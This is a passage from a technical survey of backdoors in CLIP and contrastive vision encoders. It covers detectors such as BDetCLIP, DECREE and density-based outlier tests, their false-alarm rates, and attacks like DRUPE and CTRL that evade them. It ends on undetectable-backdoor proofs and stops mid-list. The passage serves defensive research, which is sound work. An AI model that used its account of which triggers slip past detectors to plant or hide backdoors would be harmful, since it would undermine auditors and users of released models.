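Testing images with a CLIP model's text encoder takes much less computation. *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) compares each image with two kinds of text for every class on a list. For "goldfish", the relevant texts describe its colour, body shape, fins, scales and behaviour. The irrelevant text is "A photo of a goldfish" followed by a random sentence, such as one about sunlight on a city street.

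An ordinary photograph's similarity to detailed descriptions falls when a random sentence replaces the details, because those details can match shapes, colours and textures in the picture. A trigger is usually a meaningless pattern that the encoder has learned to associate with a short caption. The embedding of a triggered image keeps little of the picture's visible detail, so its similarity to the texts changes less when the details are replaced.

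The test adds up this difference over all classes, because the defender doesn't know what the image shows. Let $u$ be the image's embedding, $d_j$ the average embedding of the descriptions for class $j$, and $r_j$ the embedding of its irrelevant text, all scaled to length 1. The score is

$$\Omega(x) = \sum_j \left(u \cdot d_j - u \cdot r_j\right) = u \cdot w, \qquad w = \sum_j \left(d_j - r_j\right)$$

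A low score counts as evidence of a trigger. If a clean image had an average similarity of 0.20 with the descriptions and 0.15 with the irrelevant texts, it would score 50 over 1,000 classes. A triggered image with averages of 0.16 and 0.15 would score 10.

In the form on the right, the vector $w$ is the same for every image, so testing a new image takes one encoder call and one dot product. Niu and colleagues tested 50,000 images in just over three minutes. TeCo, which distorts each image with blur, noise and other effects and checks how its label changes, took more than ten hours.

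The same form also has a weakness, because triggered images with nearly identical embeddings get nearly identical scores, so the test tends to catch or miss them all together. With 1,000 classes, almost all the descriptions are about something the picture doesn't show, so the score mostly measures how far an embedding leans towards detailed descriptions in general. An attacker might be able to move the triggered cluster in that direction. Niu and colleagues leave attackers who know the method to future work.

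### Results and the source of the texts

Niu and colleagues tested CLIP models on sets in which 30% of the images contained a trigger. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over two to four attacks except in the last two rows.

| Model or dataset | Target | TeCo | BDetCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50, ImageNet | Ant | 0.945 | 0.964 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, ImageNet | Banana | 0.890 | 0.946 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, ImageNet | Basketball | 0.881 | 0.975 |
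| CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet | Ant | 0.845 | 0.942 |
| Photographs of food | Baklava | 0.892 | 0.959 |
| Caltech101 | Dalmatian | 0.775 | 0.983 |
| BadCLIP | Banana | 0.443 | 0.694 |
| BadCLIP after an attempted repair | Banana | 0.433 | 0.909 |

BDetCLIP clearly fails on BadCLIP's optimised patch. STRIP, an older test that blends other pictures into the image, did better, with an AUROC of 0.794. After fine-tuning meant to remove the backdoor, the trigger still worked on 90% of images, but BDetCLIP detected it much more easily.

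GPT-4 wrote the texts. Writing both kinds for the 101 food classes took about 17 minutes and $2.50, so 1,000 classes would cost about $25 at the same rate. The defender pays this once and can reuse the texts for any CLIP model. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, wrote texts that gave AUROC values between 0.947 and 0.983.

The length of the random sentences matters more than the choice of language model. Raising the limit from 10 words to 30 lowered the average AUROC over four attacks from 0.950 to 0.862, and lowered the AUROC for a trigger blended into the whole image from 0.887 to 0.644. Niu and colleagues explain that a long random text outweighs the class name, which makes the scores of triggered images more like those of clean ones. Using one description per class instead of five lowered the average only from 0.964 to 0.950.

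Niu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the lowest score in a small set of known clean images. A new clean image from the same source will score below all $n$ images in the set about once in $n + 1$ times, so with 99 clean images the false-alarm rate should be about 1%. A larger set lowers the threshold and lets more triggered images pass. They report AUROC values but no detection rates at this threshold, so it is hard to tell how many triggers a defender would catch.

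### Finding planted examples by the density of their neighbourhood

Someone who has the training data can search it for the planted examples. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) do this with a standard method for finding outliers. They train a CLIP model on the untrusted data and then examine where each training image lies in the model's embedding space.

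1. Embed the image to be tested.
2. Draw a random batch of 2,048 image-text pairs from the dataset and embed them.
3. Find the 16 embeddings closest to the image's own.
4. Compare the image's distance to its 16th neighbour with the same distance for each of those neighbours.

Let $q$ be the tested embedding, $N_k(q)$ its $k$ nearest neighbours, and $d_k(\cdot)$ the distance from an embedding to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The simplified local outlier factor is

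$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

If the image's 16th-nearest neighbour is at a distance of 0.6, and each neighbour has its own 16th-nearest neighbour at 0.3, the score is 2, which means the image's surroundings are much emptier than those of its neighbours. A score near 1 is normal. Using the k-distance $d_k(q)$ alone is simpler and works about as well in many cases.

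Planted examples have no close neighbours because they are rare, even though a backdoor pulls triggered images together. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a batch of 2,048 pairs contains about 0.2 planted examples on average, so a planted image's nearest neighbours in the batch are almost always clean images, which are far away.

Rarity doesn't explain all the results, though. With 1% of the data poisoned, a batch contains about 20 planted examples, enough to supply all 16 neighbours, yet the AUROC was still 1.000. The triggered cluster must therefore differ from ordinary neighbourhoods in some other way, perhaps by being more loosely packed. At 10% poisoning, SLOF's AUROC fell to 0.630, but using 256 neighbours instead of 16 raised it to 0.9999.

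### Accuracy and the claim of 15 minutes

Huang, Erfani and colleagues ran their tests on the 2.3 million image-caption pairs they could still download from Conceptual Captions, a dataset collected from the web. The table gives the AUROC for six kinds of planted example.

| Trigger | SLOF, ResNet-50 | SLOF, ViT-B/16 | k-distance, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.985 |
| Patch, with captions unchanged | 0.971 | 0.715 | 0.692 |
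| Photo filter | 0.996 | 0.977 | 0.991 |
| Warping | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.985 |
| Blended picture | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.997 |
| Stripes | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.993 |

The hardest case is when the attacker leaves the captions unchanged and adds the patch only to images whose captions already name the target. This backdoor also worked poorly on the transformer, with a success rate of 19%. A defender who wants to train a transformer can still clean the data with a ResNet-50 first.

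On the ResNet-50, catching 95% of the patch examples meant flagging only 0.25% of the clean ones. That would be about 5,700 clean pairs for 220 planted ones, a small loss when the aim is to clean a dataset. Many of the high-scoring clean pairs are useless for training anyway, such as those with placeholders for images that are no longer available. The scan also found what looks like a trigger that nobody had planted.

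Removing the highest-scoring 10% of pairs and retraining reduced the patch's success rate from 100% to 0%, while zero-shot accuracy fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. These scores came from a variant of SLOF that adjusts each ratio for the local dimension of the data. This procedure worked less well for the photo filter and for a set of three triggers with different targets, which still had success rates of 9.6% and 15%, respectively.

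Huang, Erfani and colleagues say that this approach can clean a dataset of millions of pairs in 15 minutes on four A100 graphics processors. The 15 minutes cover the scan but exclude training. Training the CLIP model that supplies the embeddings took about 100 GPU-hours, or roughly a day on the same four processors, and training a new model on the cleaned data takes about as long. The scan is faster than two older methods, which took 4.1 and 11.2 hours on the same hardware.

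In another experiment, the attacker controlled training and penalised high SLOF scores for planted examples. Detection got slightly better, with an AUROC of 1.000. The penalty makes an example look ordinary among one batch of neighbours, but the defender draws a different batch. This was one experiment with one trigger, so it is weak evidence about what a more careful attacker could do.

### Does the density pattern hold without captions?

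Chen and colleagues object that the pattern does not hold for encoders trained on images alone. In their comparison with DEFUSE, the density test (labelled DBCL) performed close to chance against SSLBackdoor and BLTO on image-only ResNets. The BLTO result is useful evidence because Huang, Erfani and colleagues detected the same attack with an AUROC of 0.999 when CLIP was trained on captions.

The share of triggered images can't fully explain the difference. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with 1% triggered images, the density test caught 94% of the examples with poisoned captions, slightly more than DEFUSE did. But the density test caught only 8.5% of SSLBackdoor's examples and 13.6% of BadEncoder's, close to the 10% that random removal would catch.

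But the density test also caught only 19.5% of triggered images from BadCLIP, which attacks a vision-language model, so training with captions isn't enough to make the test work. The test might instead suit attacks that plant a small number of examples and leave the training procedure unchanged, which is the case Huang, Erfani and colleagues designed it for.

### From flagged images to a verdict on the encoder

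A detector that tests single images can also provide evidence about the encoder, if somebody is using the trigger. For example, a hypothetical detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean images will flag about 100 in a clean batch of 10,000, with a standard deviation across batches of $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}$, or about 10.

Now suppose that 40 of the 10,000 images carry a trigger and the detector catches 90% of them. It flags 36 triggered images and about 100 clean ones. The total is 3.6 standard deviations above what a clean stream would give, which would happen by chance only a few times in 10,000. In general, with $N$ images, $m$ of them triggered, a detection rate $t$ and a false-alarm rate $a$, the excess in standard deviations is

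$$z = \frac{m\,(t - a)}{\sqrt{N a (1 - a)}}$$

The false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate here. The table compares the hypothetical detector with BackdoorIDS, using BackdoorIDS's measured rates for BadCLIP on ViT-B/32.

| Detector | Flags expected without triggers | Standard deviation | Extra flags from 40 triggered images | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
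| Invented, 1% false alarms | 100 | 10 | 36 | 3.6 |
| BackdoorIDS, 8 × 8 grid | 667 | 25 | 32 | 1.3 |
| BackdoorIDS, 16 × 16 grid | 2,576 | 44 | 28 | 0.6 |

With the default grid, the 40 triggered images are too few to stand out from the normal variation. About 225 would be needed to stand out as clearly as 40 do with the invented detector.

The calculation also assumes that the defender knows the false-alarm rate exactly. If the defender estimated the 1% from 1,000 clean images, the estimate would be uncertain by about 0.3 percentage points, or 31 flags in 10,000. Including this uncertainty reduces the excess from 3.6 standard deviations to about 1.1. With 10,000 clean images, the excess would be 2.5 standard deviations. The clean images should come from the same source as the stream, because a switch from studio photographs to blurry phone pictures could raise the number of flags without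 any attack. Near-duplicates, such as frames from one video, also make the count vary more than the formula predicts.

A defender cannot tell from a stream without triggers whether the encoder is backdoored, because a backdoored encoder and a clean one would both produce about 100 flags per 10,000 images, however long the defender watched. An attacker who needs the trigger only once could wait for years, and a single triggered image would not change the count noticeably, though the detector might still block that image.

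Inspecting the flagged images can provide stronger evidence than counting them. If several share a sticker or a faint texture, the defender has a suspected trigger and can run the stamping test on it. BackdoorIDS can help locate a patch trigger if the defender masks the same image in several random orders and notes which cells are always hidden by the time the embedding jumps. A positive stamping test is evidence about the encoder regardless of the detector's false-alarm rate.

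Finding planted examples in the training data is weaker evidence of a backdoor, because the encoder may not have learned from them. When Huang, Erfani and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 on data in which 0.1% of the images were warped, the k-distance detected the planted examples with an AUROC of 0.985, but the trigger worked on only 12% of test images.

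## False alarms in clean encoders

DECREE flagged two encoders that nobody had tampered with. A clean encoder can have a trigger-like weakness for at least two reasons. Optimisation can find a pattern that exploits the way an encoder processes images in general, and the encoder can learn an unintended association from repeated images in its training data.

### One pattern that fools many clean encoders

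InverTune finds a likely target with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that changes a model's output for almost any image. Unlike a planted trigger, it requires no change to the model, because the attacker searches for it after training. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, define two kinds for CLIP. Let $f$ be the image encoder, $\delta$ the pattern and $z$ the embedding of a text the attacker has chosen. Averaged over many images $x$, the two searches are

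$$\text{untargeted: } \min_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta), f(x)\big) \qquad \text{targeted: } \max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta), z\big)$$

In both cases, no pixel value may change by more than 12/255. The untargeted pattern pushes each embedding away from its original position, but not necessarily towards the others. The targeted pattern pulls all images towards one text, as a trigger with a target caption does.

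This is almost the same problem that a trigger search solves. DECREE looks for the smallest pattern that reaches a fixed similarity, while the perturbation search looks for the strongest effect a pattern of fixed size can have. A faint pattern can also count as quite large on DECREE's scale. Shifting a mid-grey pixel by 12/255 towards black or white takes a mask value of 24/255, so a pattern that does this everywhere scores 0.094, just under the threshold of 0.1. If such a pattern raised the mean pairwise similarity of a clean encoder's embeddings to 0.99, DECREE could flag the encoder. A pattern can fool a zero-shot classifier with a much weaker effect than that, which may be why most clean encoders pass.

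The same pattern can work on many encoders. *X-Transfer Attacks* draws on a pool of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP encoders and uses a quarter of them at each step, favouring those that the pattern has fooled least so far. The resulting patterns also work on encoders outside the pool, on other datasets, and on models that caption images or answer questions about them. They transfer better when the pool is larger. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) also optimises one pattern for all images, so that a model reads them as a chosen concept. It applies random transformations during the search to make the pattern more robust.

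An auditor can use this transfer as a clue. If a recovered pattern also works on several independently trained encoders, it probably exploits a weakness they share, unless the encoders were trained on the same poisoned data. Failure to transfer is a weaker clue. A pattern optimised on one encoder may fail on others because the search never included them, so the failure doesn't show that somebody planted the pattern.

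### The birthday cake in Conceptual Captions

The other cause is repetition in the training data. Huang, Erfani and colleagues ran their outlier test for planted examples on Conceptual Captions without planting anything, and looked through the highest-scoring images by hand. They found 798 similar pictures that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These made up about 0.03% of the dataset, about three times the 0.01% that was enough to plant a patch trigger in their own experiments.

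To see whether models had learned a trigger from these pictures, they searched for one on two CLIP models. One was their own, trained on Conceptual Captions. The other was a ResNet-50 model released by the OpenCLIP project and trained on a larger public dataset, CC12M. With $m$ for the mask, $t$ for the pattern, $x'$ for the stamped image and $z$ for the embedding of the cake caption, the search minimises

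$$-\cos\big(f(x'), z\big) + \alpha \lVert m \rVert_1 + \beta\big(\text{TV}(m) + \text{TV}(t)\big)$$

Total variation (TV) measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, so the last term favours smooth shapes. The printed formula omits the first minus sign. Without it, the formula would push images away from the caption, so the omission must be a slip.

The recovered pattern made 92.38% of ImageNet test images match the cake caption on the researchers' own model and 98.92% on the OpenCLIP model. The project's page, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, gives 98.8% for the OpenCLIP model on the ImageNet validation set. According to the page, the researchers added the cake caption to the ImageNet classes as an extra candidate and counted a stamped image as a success if that caption was the closest match.

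These figures are less conclusive than they look because of how the search started. The mask began at 1 everywhere and the pattern began as one of the cake pictures, so at the first step every "stamped" image was a picture of a cake. A model that matches it to a caption about a birthday cake is working correctly. The search then lets some of the original image show through, but the paper doesn't state how large the final mask was. Matching a stamped photograph of a bridge to a cake caption would be a serious weakness if the cake were small or faint, but not if it hid most of the bridge.

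Huang, Erfani and colleagues anticipate the objection that their search might find a trigger for any caption. They repeated it twice for "a photo of great white shark", and the patterns worked on only 45.37% and 13.09% of images. But these searches started from random values rather than a picture of a shark, which gave the cake search a considerable advantage. ImageNet also has classes for other sharks but none for birthday cakes, so the shark caption has to match an image better than similar captions do. A fairer control would start from a shark photograph, or start the cake search from random values.

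Repeated pictures also differ from planted examples in that the cake pictures resemble each other as a whole, while images with a planted patch share only the patch. The cake pictures teach the encoder to link that kind of picture with that caption, but they don't specifically teach it to ignore the rest of an image when a cake appears in it.

The most direct test would be to remove the 798 pairs, train the model again and try the same pattern on it. If the success rate stayed high, the repetition could not be the cause. Training one such model takes about 100 GPU-hours by the paper's estimate. A check that takes less compute is to try the pattern on a CLIP model with different training data, although a pattern recognisable as a cake might work there too. The paper reports neither test. It also counts the cake pictures only in Conceptual Captions, so we don't know how many were in the OpenCLIP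 model's training data. An unplanted trigger is a plausible but unproven explanation of the results.

### Should an audit report a trigger that nobody planted?

The strongest reason to report this weakness is that an attacker can use it. Conceptual Captions is public, so anyone can find the cake pictures and run the same search on the released model. People whose photographs are misclassified are also harmed as much by an accidental weakness as by a planted one.

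Universal perturbations exist for many clean encoders. If an audit counted every pattern that fools a model as a backdoor, it would flag nearly all encoders and would not help anyone find the sabotaged ones. A finding of sabotage is also an accusation against the publisher, and gives users reason to suspect all of the publisher's other releases.

It therefore makes sense to report the weakness separately from the evidence that someone planted it. For the weakness, the report should give the pattern's size, its success rate on images not used in the search, and the target it leads to. The target matters because it affects how serious the problem is. The cake caption was chosen because the experimenters had listed it as a candidate, and most systems have no reason to include it. A pattern that led to "authorised employee" on a door camera would be much worse.

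As evidence of planting, the report should state whether the pattern also works on a reference model and whether the training data contains something that explains it. Neither can establish intent, because an attacker could deliberately upload 800 innocent-looking cake pictures, and the resulting encoder would look just like one that had learned from accidental repetition.

The answer to this question also affects the published error rates. Wang and colleagues try to filter out the trigger-like vectors they found in OpenAI's clean CLIP, and count a clean model as a false alarm if AMDET still flags it. Feng and colleagues likewise count the two clean encoders that DECREE flagged as errors. An auditor who wants to know whether an encoder is safe to use, whatever the cause of a weakness, might find some of these alarms useful.

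### Why a threshold may not carry over

DECREE's threshold comes mainly from an argument about attackers rather than from measurements on known encoders, so it may not suit clean encoders with a different architecture or training.

In Feng and colleagues' results, DECREE is slightly less accurate with one threshold for all encoders than with a separate threshold for each group. Its AUROC is 0.998 overall, but 0.999 among the encoders trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.000 both among those trained on ImageNet and among the CLIP encoders. This is because the best cutoff differs between groups. A single threshold could reduce accuracy much more for encoders unlike any in the test, such as the clean vision transformers that score 0.3 or more.

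AMDET shows a larger effect. Wang and colleagues used the same three conditions for every text encoder. These conditions look too strict for SigLIP, where all the errors were missed backdoors, and too loose for CLIP, where many of the errors were false alarms.

The false alarm rate also depends on the measure used to choose a threshold. Wang and colleagues chose the required share of positive curvature values that gave the highest F1 score. F1 depends on how many of the tested models have a backdoor, and half the models in their overall test set did. An auditor who expects one backdoored encoder in 100 should accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms. Some of Wang and colleagues' other results suggest that a stricter condition can reduce false alarms without causing more misses. Raising the share of prompts that must show high token similarity from 80% to 99% increased precision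 from 70.19% to 75.65%, while recall stayed at 97.33%.

### How uncertain two false alarms in 111 are

DECREE raised false alarms on 2 of 111 clean encoders, a rate of 1.8%. Because the sample is small, the exact 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.2% to 6.4%. The intervals for the separate groups are even wider.

| Clean encoders | Number | False alarms | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 2 | 0.8% to 22% |
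| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0 | 0% to 12% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 0 | 0% to 22% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 12 | 0 | 0% to 26% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 24 | 0 | 0% to 14% |
| All | 111 | 2 | 0.2% to 6.4% |

If the two sets of clean CLIP encoders are the same 12, as seems likely, the CLIP interval widens to 26%. Even that is optimistic, because the formula assumes independent encoders, and Feng and colleagues made all of theirs by fine-tuning one downloaded model. All 12 may pass because the original model would pass. None of these intervals accounts for the added uncertainty about architectures that weren't tested.

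### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

Suppose an auditor scans 10,000 encoders with DECREE, and 100 of them have a backdoor. DECREE detected 330 of 333 backdoored encoders in the tests, so it should detect about 99 of the 100. At a false-alarm rate of 1.8%, it should also flag about 178 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about 99 of the 277 alarms, or 36%, would be real.

In general, let $\pi$ be the share of encoders with a backdoor, $t$ the detection rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are true is

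$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)a}$$

The share of true alarms depends heavily on $a$. It would be about 82% at the low end of DECREE's interval for $a$ (0.2%) and about 14% at the high end (6.4%). An auditor who quotes only the 36% greatly overstates how precisely 111 clean encoders can determine this share.

AMDET's false-alarm rate has to be calculated from its precision and recall, which also requires the number of clean models. Wang and colleagues trained 20 backdoored models for each of 15 trigger lengths, so each row of their results covers 300 backdoored models. For CLIP with a text target, AMDET detected 275 of these (91.67% recall), and its precision of 87.30% implies 40 false alarms. Wang and colleagues used 1,800 clean models in total, the same as the number of backdoored ones, but don't state how many each row includes.

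The table assumes that each row has 300 clean models, which gives a false-alarm rate of 40/300, or about 13%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 18%. It is also possible that all 600 clean CLIP models appear in both CLIP rows, because a clean model has no target type. The rate would then be 40/600, or 6.7%. If one model in 100 is backdoored, about 6.5% of alarms would be true under the first assumption and 12% under the second.

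| Share of encoders with a backdoor | DECREE: share of alarms that are true | AMDET on CLIP: share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 87% |
| 1 in 10 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 6.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 0.7% |

The first row is close to the conditions of a typical experiment, so published precision can look reassuring. In AMDET's ablation test on CLIP, precision was 75.65%, but by the same calculation only about 3% of alarms would be true if one encoder in 100 were backdoored. SigLIP's precision was perfect, but no false alarms in 300 clean models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 1.2%. At that rate, only about 40% of alarms would be true.

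The figure of one in 100 is an assumption, and the right value depends on where the encoder comes from. A copy of CLIP from an anonymous account deserves more suspicion than the original release. A scan can still be useful when only a small share of its alarms are true. DECREE would cut the auditor's list from 10,000 encoders to 277, which may be few enough to examine more closely. But one alarm is not enough evidence to announce that an encoder has a backdoor.

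### Ways to reduce false alarms

**Testing more clean encoders.** For about half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate has to be about as low as the share of encoders with a backdoor. To show that the rate is below 1%, an auditor would need to scan about 370 clean encoders with no false alarms. The variety of these encoders matters as much as their number, because a thousand fine-tuned copies of one model mostly show how that model behaves. They should differ in architecture, training data, publisher and random starting weights. There are too few large CLIP models for this, so an auditor may have to train smaller ones and accept that the threshold may not fit the large ones.

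An alarm is more reliable when a second, independent test also flags the encoder. Before the scan, the odds of a backdoor are 1 to 99. A DECREE alarm multiplies them by $t/a$, which is about 55, giving odds of 55 to 99, or a 36% chance. Suppose the second test flags 90% of backdoored encoders and 5% of clean ones. If it also raises an alarm, it multiplies the odds by 18, and the chance of a backdoor rises to 91%.

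That calculation fails if the same weakness causes both alarms. Two searches for small patterns will probably find the same natural trigger, so the second alarm would add little evidence. Rerunning DECREE from a different random start has the same problem. Comparing the encoder with a reference model, or searching the training data if it is available, is more likely to give independent evidence. AMDET can't confirm a DECREE alarm, because AMDET examines the text encoder and DECREE examines the image encoder.

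**Trying the recovered trigger on new images.** The recovered pattern can fit the search images too closely, especially if there are only 50. The auditor should set some images aside, stamp the finished pattern on them and measure the mean pairwise similarity again. If the similarity is well below the level reached in the search, the pattern probably depends on those particular images. Passing this check shows that the weakness is real, but not that somebody planted it, because universal perturbations also work on new images by definition. The cake pattern, which the researchers optimised on Conceptual Captions, worked on ImageNet.

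## Backdoors that the tests miss and the limits of detection

Missing a backdoor is more serious than raising a false alarm, which wastes an auditor's time, because the backdoor stays in use. Most backdoors missed by published tests violate at least one of five assumptions: that the trigger is small, that one trigger works on every input, that triggered embeddings cluster tightly, that the attack nearly always succeeds, and that the backdoor is in the encoder. Cryptographers have also constructed backdoors that no efficient test can find, which sets a theoretical limit on detection.

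### Triggers that cover the whole image

CTRL's frequency trigger spreads over the whole picture. When Feng and colleagues ran DECREE on an encoder with this backdoor, it scored about 0.23, and DECREE missed it because it only flags encoders that score below 0.1. They attribute the miss to having designed the search for patches. Raising the threshold enough to catch this encoder would also have flagged their examples of clean encoders, which scored lower.

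Trigger size can't be the whole explanation, though, because DECREE detected two image-wide triggers on CLIP, apparently by finding smaller patterns that also worked. CTRL may have no such smaller pattern, and part of its effect depends on the classifier trained on the encoder.

Patch triggers can also score close to the threshold. CorruptEncoder, an attack that poisons unlabelled images, scored about 0.08, so DECREE only narrowly detected it.

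### Triggers that differ from image to image

DECREE looks for one pattern that works on every image. An attack called Invisible gives each image its own faint pattern, so there is no shared pattern to find. Feng and colleagues tried to plant it with BadEncoder's method, but it succeeded on only 10.02% of images, about the chance level for ten classes. That failure is a weak reason to ignore such triggers, because warping also failed in their tests but later worked with poisoned captions. DECREE missed concept triggers such as a clock, whose appearance also varies from image to image.

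Tests on single images have an advantage here. DeDe and DEFUSE compare each image with what its embedding represents, so in principle they can detect triggered images that have nothing in common.

### Triggered embeddings that blend in

The 2024 attack DRUPE kept the embeddings of triggered images within the distribution of clean ones and evaded DECREE. Hou and colleagues also found that DECREE missed DRUPE, but that DeDe detected the attack's triggered images almost perfectly. When they filtered a classifier's training and test images with DeDe, the trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 2.1%, compared with 53.7% using the older detector ASSET.

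Other researchers got weaker results for DeDe. In tests by Chen and colleagues, DEFUSE did best against DRUPE, narrowly ahead of the density test. BackdoorIDS caught most of DRUPE's triggered images but also raised many false alarms. All of these methods test single images, so none can reveal a DRUPE backdoor before somebody uses the trigger.

### Attacks that often fail

DECREE also scored SSLBackdoor at about 0.23, although SSLBackdoor's trigger is a patch. Feng and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on fewer than 10% of images, while they designed DECREE for attacks that succeed on more than 99%. On a ten-class task, 10% is no better than chance, so this encoder may have had almost no backdoor to detect.

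A trigger that works half the time is a more serious problem. Suppose that it moves a share $p$ of the images exactly onto the target and leaves the others where they were. Suppose also that the target is as similar to ordinary images as they are to each other. The mean pairwise similarity then rises from $M'_0$ to

$$M'_e = M'_0 + p^2\,(1 - M'_0)$$

With $M'_0 = 0.2$ and $p = 0.5$, the result is 0.4. The stamping test would show this as a doubling, but DECREE searches for a patch that reaches 0.99, and the real trigger would have to work on 99.4% of the images to reach that level. DECREE could therefore find the exact trigger and still reject it.

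This case is realistic, because SSLBackdoor succeeded on 51% of images in Chen and colleagues' experiments. They used DECREE only to test single images, so their results don't show whether it would have flagged the backdoored encoder.

### Backdoors that depend on the classifier

Hou and colleagues trained classifiers on several encoders, once with clean data and once with data in which 1% of the images were backdoor examples. The table gives the attack success rates.

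| Encoder | Clean classifier data | 1% backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 10.2% | 18.8% |
| BadEncoder | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| DRUPE | 96.3% | 100.0% |
| Poisoned captions | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| CTRL | 63.8% | 95.4% |
| BadCLIP | 11.7% | 98.3% |

BadEncoder, DRUPE and poisoned captions need only a backdoored encoder to work. BadCLIP also needs backdoor examples in the classifier's training data, though the same examples have little effect on an encoder without a backdoor. An auditor who tested only a cleanly trained classifier would miss the BadCLIP backdoor, even though that backdoor also works against zero-shot classification. The figure for CTRL is the highest reached during the classifier's training, and Hou and colleagues saw it fall as training on clean data continued.

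A backdoor can also sit outside the encoders altogether, as in prompt-tuned models, where the attacker hides it in an added network.

### Why defences built for classifiers transfer poorly

In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) compared backdoors in ordinary classifiers with backdoors in encoders trained by contrastive learning on images alone. For their main comparisons, they poisoned 1% of the training data, adding the trigger only to images of the target class.

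A classifier can learn the trigger from the poisoned images and everything else from the clean ones. Contrastive training has no labels to connect the trigger with the target class, so the encoder must learn both the trigger, which links the poisoned images to each other, and their visible content, which links them to the target class. If the trigger is too strong, the encoder doesn't learn the link to the target class. With SimCLR, a common contrastive method, a trigger patch of size 5 succeeded on 57.0% of images, but one of size 10 succeeded on only 0.1%. Classifier backdoors kept working as the trigger got stronger.

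Two clues that older defences use are weaker in contrastive encoders. In a classifier, the training loss falls much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones because the trigger is easy to learn, but in a contrastive encoder it falls at about the same rate on both. Poisoned images also form a separate group in a classifier's internal representations, but mix with the target class in the encoder's embedding space.

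Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on the first clue, and SCAn, which looks for classes that seem to contain two groups, relies on the second. Li and colleagues tested both methods, along with Neural Cleanse, on models trained with CIFAR-10.

| Defence and trigger | Measure | Classifier | Contrastive encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, frequency trigger | Poisoned images caught when isolating 1% of the data | 92.8% | 2.4% |
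| SCAn, frequency trigger | Poisoned images caught at 0.5% false alarms | 63.0% | 28.0% |
| SCAn, patch | Poisoned images caught at 2% false alarms | 85.5% | 76.7% |
| Neural Cleanse, patch | Anomaly index (flags above 2) | 4.57 | 1.09 |
| Neural Cleanse, frequency trigger | Anomaly index (flags above 2) | 1.47 | 0.72 |

The evidence is clearest for Anti-Backdoor Learning. SCAn remains fairly effective against the patch if the defender accepts more false alarms. Neural Cleanse misses the frequency trigger even in a classifier, so contrastive learning can't be the only reason for that failure.

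Li and colleagues also trained classifiers for tasks the attacker had not targeted. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-100, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 53.3% to 18.1% when the images carried the trigger, and the classifier assigned most triggered images to a single wrong class. A missing target class therefore doesn't by itself explain why Neural Cleanse finds no backdoor in such a classifier.

Triggered images mix with the target class, but they also form a much tighter cluster than any class of clean images, which gives another way to detect them. Li and colleagues removed the densest clusters from the training data, which removed 96.6% of the poisoned images and 10.2% of the clean ones. After retraining, the trigger worked on 13.3% of images. A stricter setting removed only 0.4% of the clean images but left enough poisoned ones that the trigger worked on 43.8% of images.

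This filter removes images in unusually crowded regions, whereas the outlier test of Huang, Erfani and colleagues flags images in unusually sparse ones. This difference may explain why the outlier test performed close to chance on some encoders trained without captions.

### Backdoors that no efficient auditor can find

Better tests might catch many of these backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that testing cannot catch others. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it work out how to alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it. The bank wants to know whether such a key exists.

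They prove two main results, each for auditors with a different kind of access. An auditor is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| | Auditor can only run the classifier | Auditor sees the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Models from two training methods: random Fourier features, and a network with one hidden layer |
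| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain lattice problems are hard (Fourier features), or the planted clique problem is hard (one-layer network) |
| What an efficient auditor can't do | Find an input on which the original and the backdoored classifier differ | Tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one |

A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Lattice problems concern regular grids of points in many dimensions. The planted clique problem is to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. Most cryptographers believe that such problems have no efficient solution, but nobody has proved it.

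The result for an auditor who can run the classifier but cannot see its weights holds even if the auditor can compare it with the clean original. Seeing some altered inputs would not help much, because the auditor still couldn't produce new ones.

In the result that covers an auditor who can see the weights, the attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the program's random numbers. The backdoor stays hidden even if the attacker reveals those numbers.

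### A game in which the defender sees the trigger

Since a backdoor can be undetectable in the model, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can recognise the trigger when it arrives. They define a game with functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function $f$ from an agreed class of functions.
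2. Chance picks an input $x^*$ from the distribution to be the trigger.
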